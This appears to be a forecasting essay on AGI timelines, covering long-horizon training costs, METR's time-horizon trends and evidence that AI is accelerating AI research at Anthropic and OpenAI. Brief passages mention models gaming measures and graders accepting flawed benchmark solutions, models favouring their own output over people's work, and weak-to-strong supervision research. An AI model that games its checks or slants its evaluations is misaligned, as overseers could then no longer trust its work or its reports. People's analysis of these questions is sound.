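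Later studies support some of his reasons. Khatri and colleagues found that models trained with better methods learn faster and reach a higher ceiling, and in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pretraining gained more from the same reinforcement learning. These results make a rate well above zero likely. But a strong incentive does not guarantee fast progress, and neither study used episodes nearly as long as a day of work.

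### From efficiency to years

Suppose that training a model on long tasks takes R times as much computation as a company can afford. Its computing budget grows by a factor of g each year, and better methods reduce the computation needed by a factor of e each year. After t years the company can do (g × e)ᵗ times as much as it can now. Setting this equal to R gives the wait:

wait = ln R ÷ ln(g × e)

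A breakthrough that makes training k times more efficient, on top of the usual yearly improvement, reduces R to R/k. The time it saves is therefore

time saved = ln k ÷ ln(g × e)

If R is 1,000 and both g and e are 3, the company waits 6.91 ÷ 2.20 = 3.1 years. A tenfold gain saves 2.30 ÷ 2.20 = 1.0 years.

| Budget growth (g) | Efficiency growth (e) | Wait if R = 1,000 | Saved by a tenfold gain |
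|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 3 | 3 | 3.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 | 10 | 2.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 3 | 1.57 | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.4 | 3 | 4.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.4 | 1.57 | 8.8 years | 2.9 years |

A gain in sample efficiency saves more time when growth in spending slows, because ordinary progress would take longer to match it. If budgets and efficiency together grow ninefold a year, a company gets a tenfold improvement in about a year without a breakthrough. If they grow 4.2-fold a year, the same improvement takes 1.6 years, so a tenfold breakthrough brings the AGI date forward by that much.

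Spending on computation is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chips are also getting cheaper, so the computation these companies can buy is growing faster than their spending.

The industry is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would rise from $770 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027, a factor of about 1.3. AI developers can grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, since most AI computation probably goes to other uses. Eventually their growth will depend on how many chips the world makes, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that a large acceleration in production would require dramatic economic changes. The rows with a g of 1.4 are therefore reasonable for the period after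 the current boom.

Efficiency gains may slow at the same time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that much of the measured progress came from applying more computation to a few inventions that work best at large scale. If so, e falls when g falls, and the last row of the table is more realistic than the one above it.

The wait also depends on R, and 1,000 is a pessimistic value. In the earlier cost example, training on year-long tasks cost $20 billion. For a company that could spend $4 billion on it, a tenth of Anthropic's current yearly rate, R would be 5 and the wait would be about nine months with g and e at 3. Under that example's most expensive assumptions, training costs $1.5 trillion, so R is 375 and the wait is 2.7 years, or 4.1 years if g is 1.4.

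A gain in efficiency can save at most the whole wait for affordable training. With an R of 375, that wait is 2.7 years, so making models a million times more efficient would save no more time than making them 1,000 times more efficient. Matching human sample efficiency could matter greatly for what AI can do afterward, but most of that improvement would not be needed to make training affordable.

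A lasting increase in the rate of progress saves more time when R is larger. If e doubles from 3 to 6 while g stays at 3, the wait falls by 0.75 years for an R of 1,000 and by 1.5 years for an R of a million, because the faster rate has longer to compound. A one-off tenfold gain saves about one year in both cases. This difference matters if automated researchers can speed up progress year after year.

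Premise 5 can also be tested against tasks that keep getting longer. METR estimated that time horizons double about every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. If companies lengthen their training tasks at that rate and cost is proportional to length, the yearly growth in budgets times the yearly gain in efficiency (g × e) has to be at least 3.3. Threefold growth in budgets is almost enough by itself. If budgets grow only 1.4-fold, efficiency has to improve about 2.3-fold a year. The threefold estimate of efficiency gains meets that requirement, but Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold does not. The premise is therefore plausible only if spending slows sharply and efficiency in long-horizon training improves at roughly the rate Patel and Han measured in small models.

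### Why the kind of gain matters

A company can cut the cost of training tenfold by using a tenth as many episodes, making each episode a tenth as long or paying a tenth as much per token. The formula gives all three the same value in years. But it leaves out the time a run takes once it has started. If every update waits for new episodes, then

length of run = number of updates × time per episode

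Suppose a run has 1,000 updates of 500 episodes each, and each episode takes a day, which is roughly a month of human work at 30 times human speed.

| Change | Cost of training | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 days |
| A tenth as many updates | 10% | 100 days |
| A tenth as many episodes per update | 10% | 1,000 days |
| Episodes a tenth as long | 10% | 100 days |
| Tokens at a tenth of the price | 10% | 1,000 days |

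If R is 1,000 and g and e are both 3, a company waits 3.1 years until it can afford the run and another 2.7 years for the run to finish, or 5.9 years in all. Cutting the price of tokens tenfold reduces the total to 4.8 years. Cutting the number of updates tenfold reduces it to 2.4 years, which saves more than three times as much time. A method that learns from fewer episodes saves this extra time only if it also needs fewer updates. If it only reduces the number of episodes per update, the run takes as long as before.

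Tokens are getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw computing capacity can now do about 1.8 times as much of this work. This improvement saves money, but it shortens training only to the extent that each agent runs faster, rather than more agents running at once.

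Running more episodes at once shortened training on Atari games. Dorner reports that an early system took 9.5 days in 2015 to learn from 200 million frames of play. By 2019 a newer one processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, using far more hardware to run many games in parallel. This worked because Atari games are short, so it would help much less with month-long projects.

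## Whether automated AI research gets round the constraint

Even if AGI needs competence at tasks that take people weeks to years (premise 1), a company may not have to train its current models on such tasks. It could automate AI research first, since many AI experiments finish within hours and produce a clear score. The automated researchers could then look for ways to learn long tasks from far fewer episodes. Cotra brought her forecast forward in 2022 partly for this reason. If the plan works, the cost of long-horizon training matters only to the extent that AI research is itself a long task.

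### Patel's argument

For a year and a half, Patel had argued that models are limited in how useful they can be at work because they learn poorly. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was probably most of a decade away or more. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected it by 2030. He thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

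He answered his critics later that month in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Taken together, the two pieces make an argument in five steps:

1. AI is already speeding up research at the leading AI companies.
2. Models are best at well-specified problems with answers that are easy to check. AI research has many of these, because a company can measure whether a new method trains a better model.
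3. Models will therefore soon match the best human researchers, and will find better training methods and better data.
4. These improvements will help in every field. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, yet both proved useful far more widely.
5. Automated research will compress as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year. The resulting models will be general in the way people are.

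Patel claims that a model only needs to be very good at one narrow field, AI research, to produce models that are good at the rest. He does not claim that current models are general, and points out that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't replace his video editor.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied to step 2 that most of the work of building AGI is defining measures that a model can't game. Patel answered with several measures that he thinks capture general progress, including how well a model predicts text held back from training, how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The video game test comes close to measuring sample efficiency directly. But a game takes hours, so the test would not show whether a method also works on projects that last months.

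Wu also doubted that AI could produce the necessary data. Patel replied that data has improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. His evidence is his study with Han, which covered public pretraining datasets but not RL environments. Companies often commission those environments from experts in each field, so the study is weak evidence about data for long tasks.

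### The analogy with mathematics

Patel is confident in step 3 largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open questions, in 88 hours. Patel attributes these results to the models' persistence and ability to connect ideas from distant fields, and he thinks the same qualities are useful in AI research.

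The AI researcher Sholto Douglas gives the example of the transformer, published in 2017. Researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to carry information across long sequences, and Douglas argues that someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier.

Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want methods that work.

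The analogy supports only the conclusion that models can make major discoveries when people supply the question and answers are easy to check. Checking is harder in AI research. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but a training experiment produces a noisy score, uses expensive chips and may give a different result at a larger scale, as Khatri and colleagues found with some reinforcement learning methods. The transformer example also relies on hindsight, because nobody knew in 2015 which of the many possible combinations of ideas would succeed, and testing each one would have required training a model.

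### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The most thorough outside evidence for step 1 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use.

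METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes the company's unreleased models.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
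| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

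Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. The result surprised even some close observers. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

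In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. She is now at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, so if only the methods improve faster,

overall speedup = s + (1 − s) × m

where s is the share of earlier progress that came from growth in compute, and m is how much faster methods now improve. If s is between a third and a half, doubling overall progress requires an m of 2.5 to 3, which is roughly Cotra's estimate. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

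Finding better methods takes labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, m is the square root of the increase in labor, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last. Cotra therefore suggests that the speedup in labor may now be about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which seems to confirm this. But METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and framing, and had found in previous research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

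METR's result is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it does not show that long-horizon training is becoming more efficient. Anthropic could have doubled its pace through gains only on tasks with quick feedback. If the same speedup applied to long-horizon training, the wait in the most expensive of the earlier examples would fall from 2.7 years to about 1.5.

### How much of the research AI does

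Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research AI does, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

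By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated with people on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. These figures depend on one copy of Claude judging another's role. The index also measures who does the work, so it can't show how much faster the research goes or whether the remaining 74% includes the most important decisions.

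OpenAI's figures have a similar limitation. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research teams were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. However, Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long agents run rather than what they discover. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than such measures suggest, and people still set its research priorities and judge the results.

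Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in a November follow-up from OpenAI, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs finished models. Performance is therefore uneven even in work that companies can test automatically.

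Better evidence about research ability comes from two experiments in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the first, Claude had to speed up code that trains a small model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

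In the second, a team of agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

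### Skills that need practice

In his essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed accepts that companies may automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce AI that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed argues that models get good at what they practice, and that AI companies lack the data models would need to practice most jobs.

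Programming is an exception because the internet holds a vast record of people doing it. For most other work, text describes the job or gives advice about it but doesn't record the steps. For example, nobody has published a full record of how thousands of founders negotiated their funding. Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to program as well as they do now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor.

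If Reed is right, better sample efficiency would not help much, because even a learner that needs a thousandth of the data still needs some. He also doesn't think simulations can supply the missing data. Automated researchers can't tell whether a simulation is accurate if they don't understand the job, and their graders may reward the wrong thing. He notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information, such as which products customers will choose, doesn't exist until people act. Reed therefore expects companies to collect the data slowly, by deploying their models throughout the economy.

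Automated researchers might get round the constraint by building a model that learns on the job, as people do, but Reed doubts that they could recognize a good learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. He gives an example from playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning a strategy, and it fails within minutes.

Reed argues convincingly that a model would not master most jobs before it leaves the data center, but less convincingly that it would learn them slowly afterward. New employees also start without the relevant data, and they learn from relatively few examples. Researchers can measure at least some of this ability without access to the wider economy. In Epoch AI's card game, for example, recent models improved with practice almost as much as people did. Nobody has shown that the ability carries over to workplaces,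 where feedback is slower and less clear.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that humans could still have very little chance of competing with an AI trained entirely inside a data center. This could be true even if Reed is right, because an AI could become extremely powerful through software and science while remaining too narrow to count as AGI.

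### Faster engineering without a new kind of model

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects automation to transform AI engineering and make experiments much easier, but not to make models "dramatically different in nature". In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will be superhuman at programming large groups of chips within a few years. He also thinks companies could automate research on the design and pretraining data of current kinds of models in two to three years.

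Lambert's reason is that engineering has clear measures, such as the number of tokens a chip processes per second or the cost of an answer. Agents can work to improve these for as long as the computing budget lasts. He doubts that they will be as good at forming hypotheses or developing intuition. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he adds that running more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, that automatable research is too narrow to outpace the exponential cost of scaling, and that resource shortages will slow companies down.

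Even on this view, automation would weaken premise 4, because tokens would get cheaper, and Lambert thinks companies can clearly fix many of the faults in today's RL environments. Automation would do much less to shorten training runs on month-long tasks.

### Models on Epoch's own work

Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch graded the work by hand against that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, though.

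The kinds of mistakes matter more than the averages. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias would grade research poorly when there is no clear score, because it would tend to reward work like its own.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index but differ by 17 points on these tasks. The index therefore misses some of what makes a model useful for research, and METR's main estimate is based on a version of that index. However, Epoch mostly analyzes AI rather than developing it, so its tasks may better indicate how well a model can write a research report than how well it can find a better training algorithm, where an experiment can show that a first attempt failed.

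### Whether choosing a direction is a long task

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that AI can carry out well-specified experiments quickly. They disagree about how well it can choose which experiments to run. If a model can learn to choose well from short episodes, companies can automate research without solving long-horizon training first. But if it takes months to tell whether a choice was good, choosing research directions is itself one of the skills that are hard to teach through long-horizon training.

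Anthropic has tested how well models choose the next step in research. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the person's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of the comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

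The test shows that models have improved, but not that they choose better than people, because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when people had chosen badly. It also covers decisions within a single session, whereas the results of deciding what a team should work on for the next six months take much longer to appear. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals.

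Researchers disagree about how long this gap will last. According to Lambert, who relies on an AI-generated summary of Patel's interview with three of them, John Schulman expects AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill expects this to take five to ten years, because researchers will still have to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next.

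Feedback is especially slow in the research that matters most here, because testing whether a method makes training on month-long tasks more efficient eventually requires training a model on month-long tasks. If a useful comparison needs ten updates and the agents work at 30 times human speed, even a perfect automated researcher could complete only about 36 such experiments one after another in a year, or three on year-long tasks. It could run many at once, but it would have to wait for an experiment to finish before using the results to plan the next.

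Automated researchers would therefore depend on short experiments that predict the results of long ones. Khatri and colleagues made such predictions successfully within a single training run, but going from hour-long to month-long tasks is a much larger extrapolation. Promising small experiments can also be misleading, as with the agents' result on supervising stronger models, which did not carry over cleanly to larger systems.

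Companies can also leave the choice of research direction to people. Anthropic argues that research would still speed up greatly, because choosing directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If people had to do 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research labor could go at most 20 times as fast. In Cotra's simple model, methods would then improve about 4.5 times as fast (the square root of 20) and overall progress would be about three times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is slower than Patel's forecast of several model generations in a year, but it would still make long-horizon training affordable much sooner, provided what researchers learn from short experiments also holds for long tasks.

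## Dates that follow from current trends

A forecaster who ignores the cost of training can date long-horizon AI by extending METR's trend. If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate,

years = doubling time in years × log₂(target ÷ current)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. Going from 10 hours to 80 hours, for example, takes three doublings, or 21 months at METR's original rate of one every seven months.

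### Extending METR's trend

METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a week is 40 hours, a 167-hour working month is 2.1 doublings away and a 2,000-hour working year is 5.6. The dates below count from September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index.

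| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (recent trend) | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 7 months (original trend) | November 2027 | December 2029 |

Older measurements support the faster rate. METR's original paper, by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) among others, reported a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released that model in February 2025, so the longest time horizon grew 48-fold in about 18 months, doubling every 3.3 months. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between. But all of this growth came above 30 minutes, so the unusually easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes does not explain it.

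The time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the human times for the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would move the dates by about four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about eight months if it is seven. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

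These dates apply to tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR calls Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Despite this improvement, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish, and the formula can't give a date without a doubling time.

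### Shorter horizons on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam argues that METR's trend greatly overstates what models can do in practice. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. According to Faisal, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time on this work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. METR's trend gives estimates for the same models that are 41 and 33 times longer.

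An 80% success rate is a stricter test than METR's usual 50%. OpenAI's data also allow a rough estimate at 50%. Udinmwen reports a 46% success rate on research tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a time horizon of around three hours. The next table gives the wait in years from each starting point, assuming that time horizons on real work double as quickly as those METR measures.

| Starting point | Month, 3.6-month doubling | Month, 7-month doubling | Year, 3.6-month doubling | Year, 7-month doubling |
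|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks at 50%: 40 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI's research tasks at 50%: 3 hours | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| OpenAI's internal work at 80%: 16 minutes | 2.8 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 7.5 |

A constant gap therefore has a limited effect on the dates. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take a year and a half at the recent rate. Slower growth would matter far more, and Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend from June to October 2026. If the three-hour horizon doubled once a year, models would need almost six years to reach month-long tasks and more than nine to reach year-long ones.

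The evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence that it is widening. Naam did not have METR measurements for the newest models, so he estimated their time horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gave 26.7 hours at 80% success for the leading model in September. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that METR's 80% horizon had passed three hours only in April. If it then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about eight hours in September. That is still 30 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, but less than a third of Naam's estimate.

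Part of the gap may also come from how OpenAI and METR measure human time. An employee who knows the company's code can finish a task faster than an outsider, so the same task would count as shorter inside OpenAI than in METR's tests. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead.

Still, the lower rows of the table are more relevant to AGI's arrival than the first, because AGI has to do real work. One would also expect a large gap if reinforcement learning mainly improves models at tasks that resemble their training.

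### Tying the trend to computation

The extrapolations so far assume that the doubling time stays the same whatever happens to spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced this assumption with a model in two parts:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective training computation, which is the physical computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
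2. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more computation for experiments, though ideas may get harder to find.

Both time horizons and OpenAI's research computation grew at roughly constant rates from the late 2010s to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that, under their model, these two facts make the growth rates proportional:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research computation

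One estimate is that a 1% increase in effective training computation lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. Another is that a 1% increase in experimental computation eventually improves algorithms by about 0.95%. Together they imply that increasing both kinds of computation by 1% eventually lengthens the time horizon by c percent, where c is 0.45 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.9. If computation grows fourfold a year, the time horizon then doubles about every seven months, as METR originally found. If computation only doubles each year, it takes about 14 months to double.

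The first estimate also implies that doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective computation. At that rate, extending it from a working week to a working year, a 50-fold increase, would take roughly 5,500 times as much.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in one family share algorithms. Time horizon rose with training computation in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of computation. One slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The line flattened slightly at the top, and most of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the test decisive.

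The forecast uses OpenAI's research computation since 2018, reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI data, and then the company's own spending projection up to 2030. In that projection, growth in computation slows from about 2028.

| Milestone on METR's tasks | If computation keeps growing at the old rate | With OpenAI's projected slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 50% success | 2029 | 2033 |
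| Month-long tasks at 80% success | n/a | 7 years later than the trend implies |

The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that milestone later, so more of the progress toward it has to happen during the slowdown. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computation would then slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

Progress since the paper has been much faster than projected in either column. On the old trend, models would reach a working week about 14 months before a working month, so in late 2027 at the earliest. GPT-6 Astra reached a working week at least a year sooner. The paper's model also assumes no software-only singularity, in which automated researchers speed up progress without more computation. That assumption may already be failing if AI assistance caused part of the recent acceleration, as METR tentatively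 concluded about Anthropic.

### Whether the fast trend can last

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* offers another explanation for the fast trend, under which time horizons could track computation again. From 2024, time horizons grew about tenfold a year, while computation grew only three- to fourfold. The post attributes the extra progress to the cheap early expansion of reinforcement learning. After two years at this rate, time horizons were about ten times as long as the old trend would have given. The post forecast a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of spending.

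The return had not happened by November 2026, since METR still found a doubling time of 3.6 months. Companies may have had more room to expand reinforcement learning than the post assumed, or better methods and AI assistance may have kept progress fast. The prediction still has a year left. If time horizons had instead doubled every seven months from September 2026, year-long tasks would arrive about a year and a half later than on the fast trend, as the second row of the first table shows.

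Total spending is still rising quickly. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) lists capital spending plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, or about $740 billion in total. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion. If their spending kept growing at this rate for another four years, it would reach almost $8 trillion in 2030. If it instead grew 1.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI projects for the largest cloud companies in 2027, it would reach about $2 trillion.

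The companies increasingly rely on borrowed money. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. The $3 trillion in that title also includes Oracle's commitments, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Commitments of this size make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but continued growth depends on lenders and on revenue from AI.

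A slowdown in spending would mostly affect the later milestones, for example if growth in computation halved at the start of 2028 and growth in time horizons halved with it.

| Doubling time until 2028 | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks without a slowdown | Year-long tasks with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | November 2027 | December 2029 | December 2031 |

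On the fast trend, models are so close to year-long tasks by 2028 that the slowdown in spending causes a delay of only four months, compared with two years on the slower trend. The date of AGI therefore depends heavily on how far models get before spending slows, which is why *METR Time Horizons* describes AGI as likely to come either during the current boom or well after it.

### When training on year-long tasks becomes affordable

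Whitfill and colleagues' model covers all research computation together, while the next table considers the cost of long episodes directly. In the earlier example, training on year-long tasks cost $20 billion. The table assumes that a company can spend $1 billion on such training today, about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and uses the earlier formula to calculate the wait. Each column uses a different yearly growth rate for the effective computation the company can afford.

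| Episodes needed | Cost today | Ninefold a year | 4.2-fold a year | 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $20 billion | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 100 million | $200 billion | 2.4 years | 3.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 1 billion | $2 trillion | 3.5 years | 5.3 years | 9.6 years |
| 10 billion | $20 trillion | 4.5 years | 6.9 years | 12.6 years |

Growth is ninefold a year when budgets and efficiency each triple. In the 4.2-fold column, efficiency still triples but budgets grow only 1.4-fold. In the 2.2-fold column, budgets also grow 1.4-fold, and efficiency improves only 1.57-fold, the yearly rate that Patel and Han measured in small models.

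As of December 2026, METR's fast trend reaches year-long tasks in about 1.4 years. In the top row, training on such tasks becomes affordable at that point if effective computation grows ninefold a year, and about eight months later if it grows 4.2-fold, so cost would delay AGI by months at most. In the bottom row, training becomes affordable about three years after that point with ninefold growth, and about five and a half years after it with 4.2-fold growth.

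The bottom row is an extreme case, requiring almost 2,000 times as many episodes as R1-Zero's full training run, with each episode equivalent to a year of human work. Starting from a capable model should reduce the number needed, though nobody has trained on tasks of this length. A higher price per episode would lengthen the wait in the same way as needing more episodes.

The table leaves out several things that could make the wait longer:

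- **The length of the run.** At 30 times human speed, ten successive updates on year-long episodes take four months and 1,000 take 33 years.
- **Experiments.** If the final run is only a tenth of the total research cost, the wait grows by one year with ninefold growth and by 1.6 years with 4.2-fold growth.
- **Tasks and graders.** Paying people to solve 10,000 year-long tasks once each would cost about $2 billion at $100 an hour and take 10,000 years of labor.
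- **Failure to learn.** A company that can afford the episodes still gains nothing from them if its model almost never succeeds.

Horizon generalization, a good critic or automated researchers could shorten the wait until training on year-long tasks is feasible. That wait would not delay AGI if AGI did not require such training.

### Published forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed of the recent short-timeline forecasts in November 2026. Its first milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather have its research done by AIs alone than by a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect this in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better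 than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of "research taste", or skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
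| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's findings at Anthropic | February 2027 |

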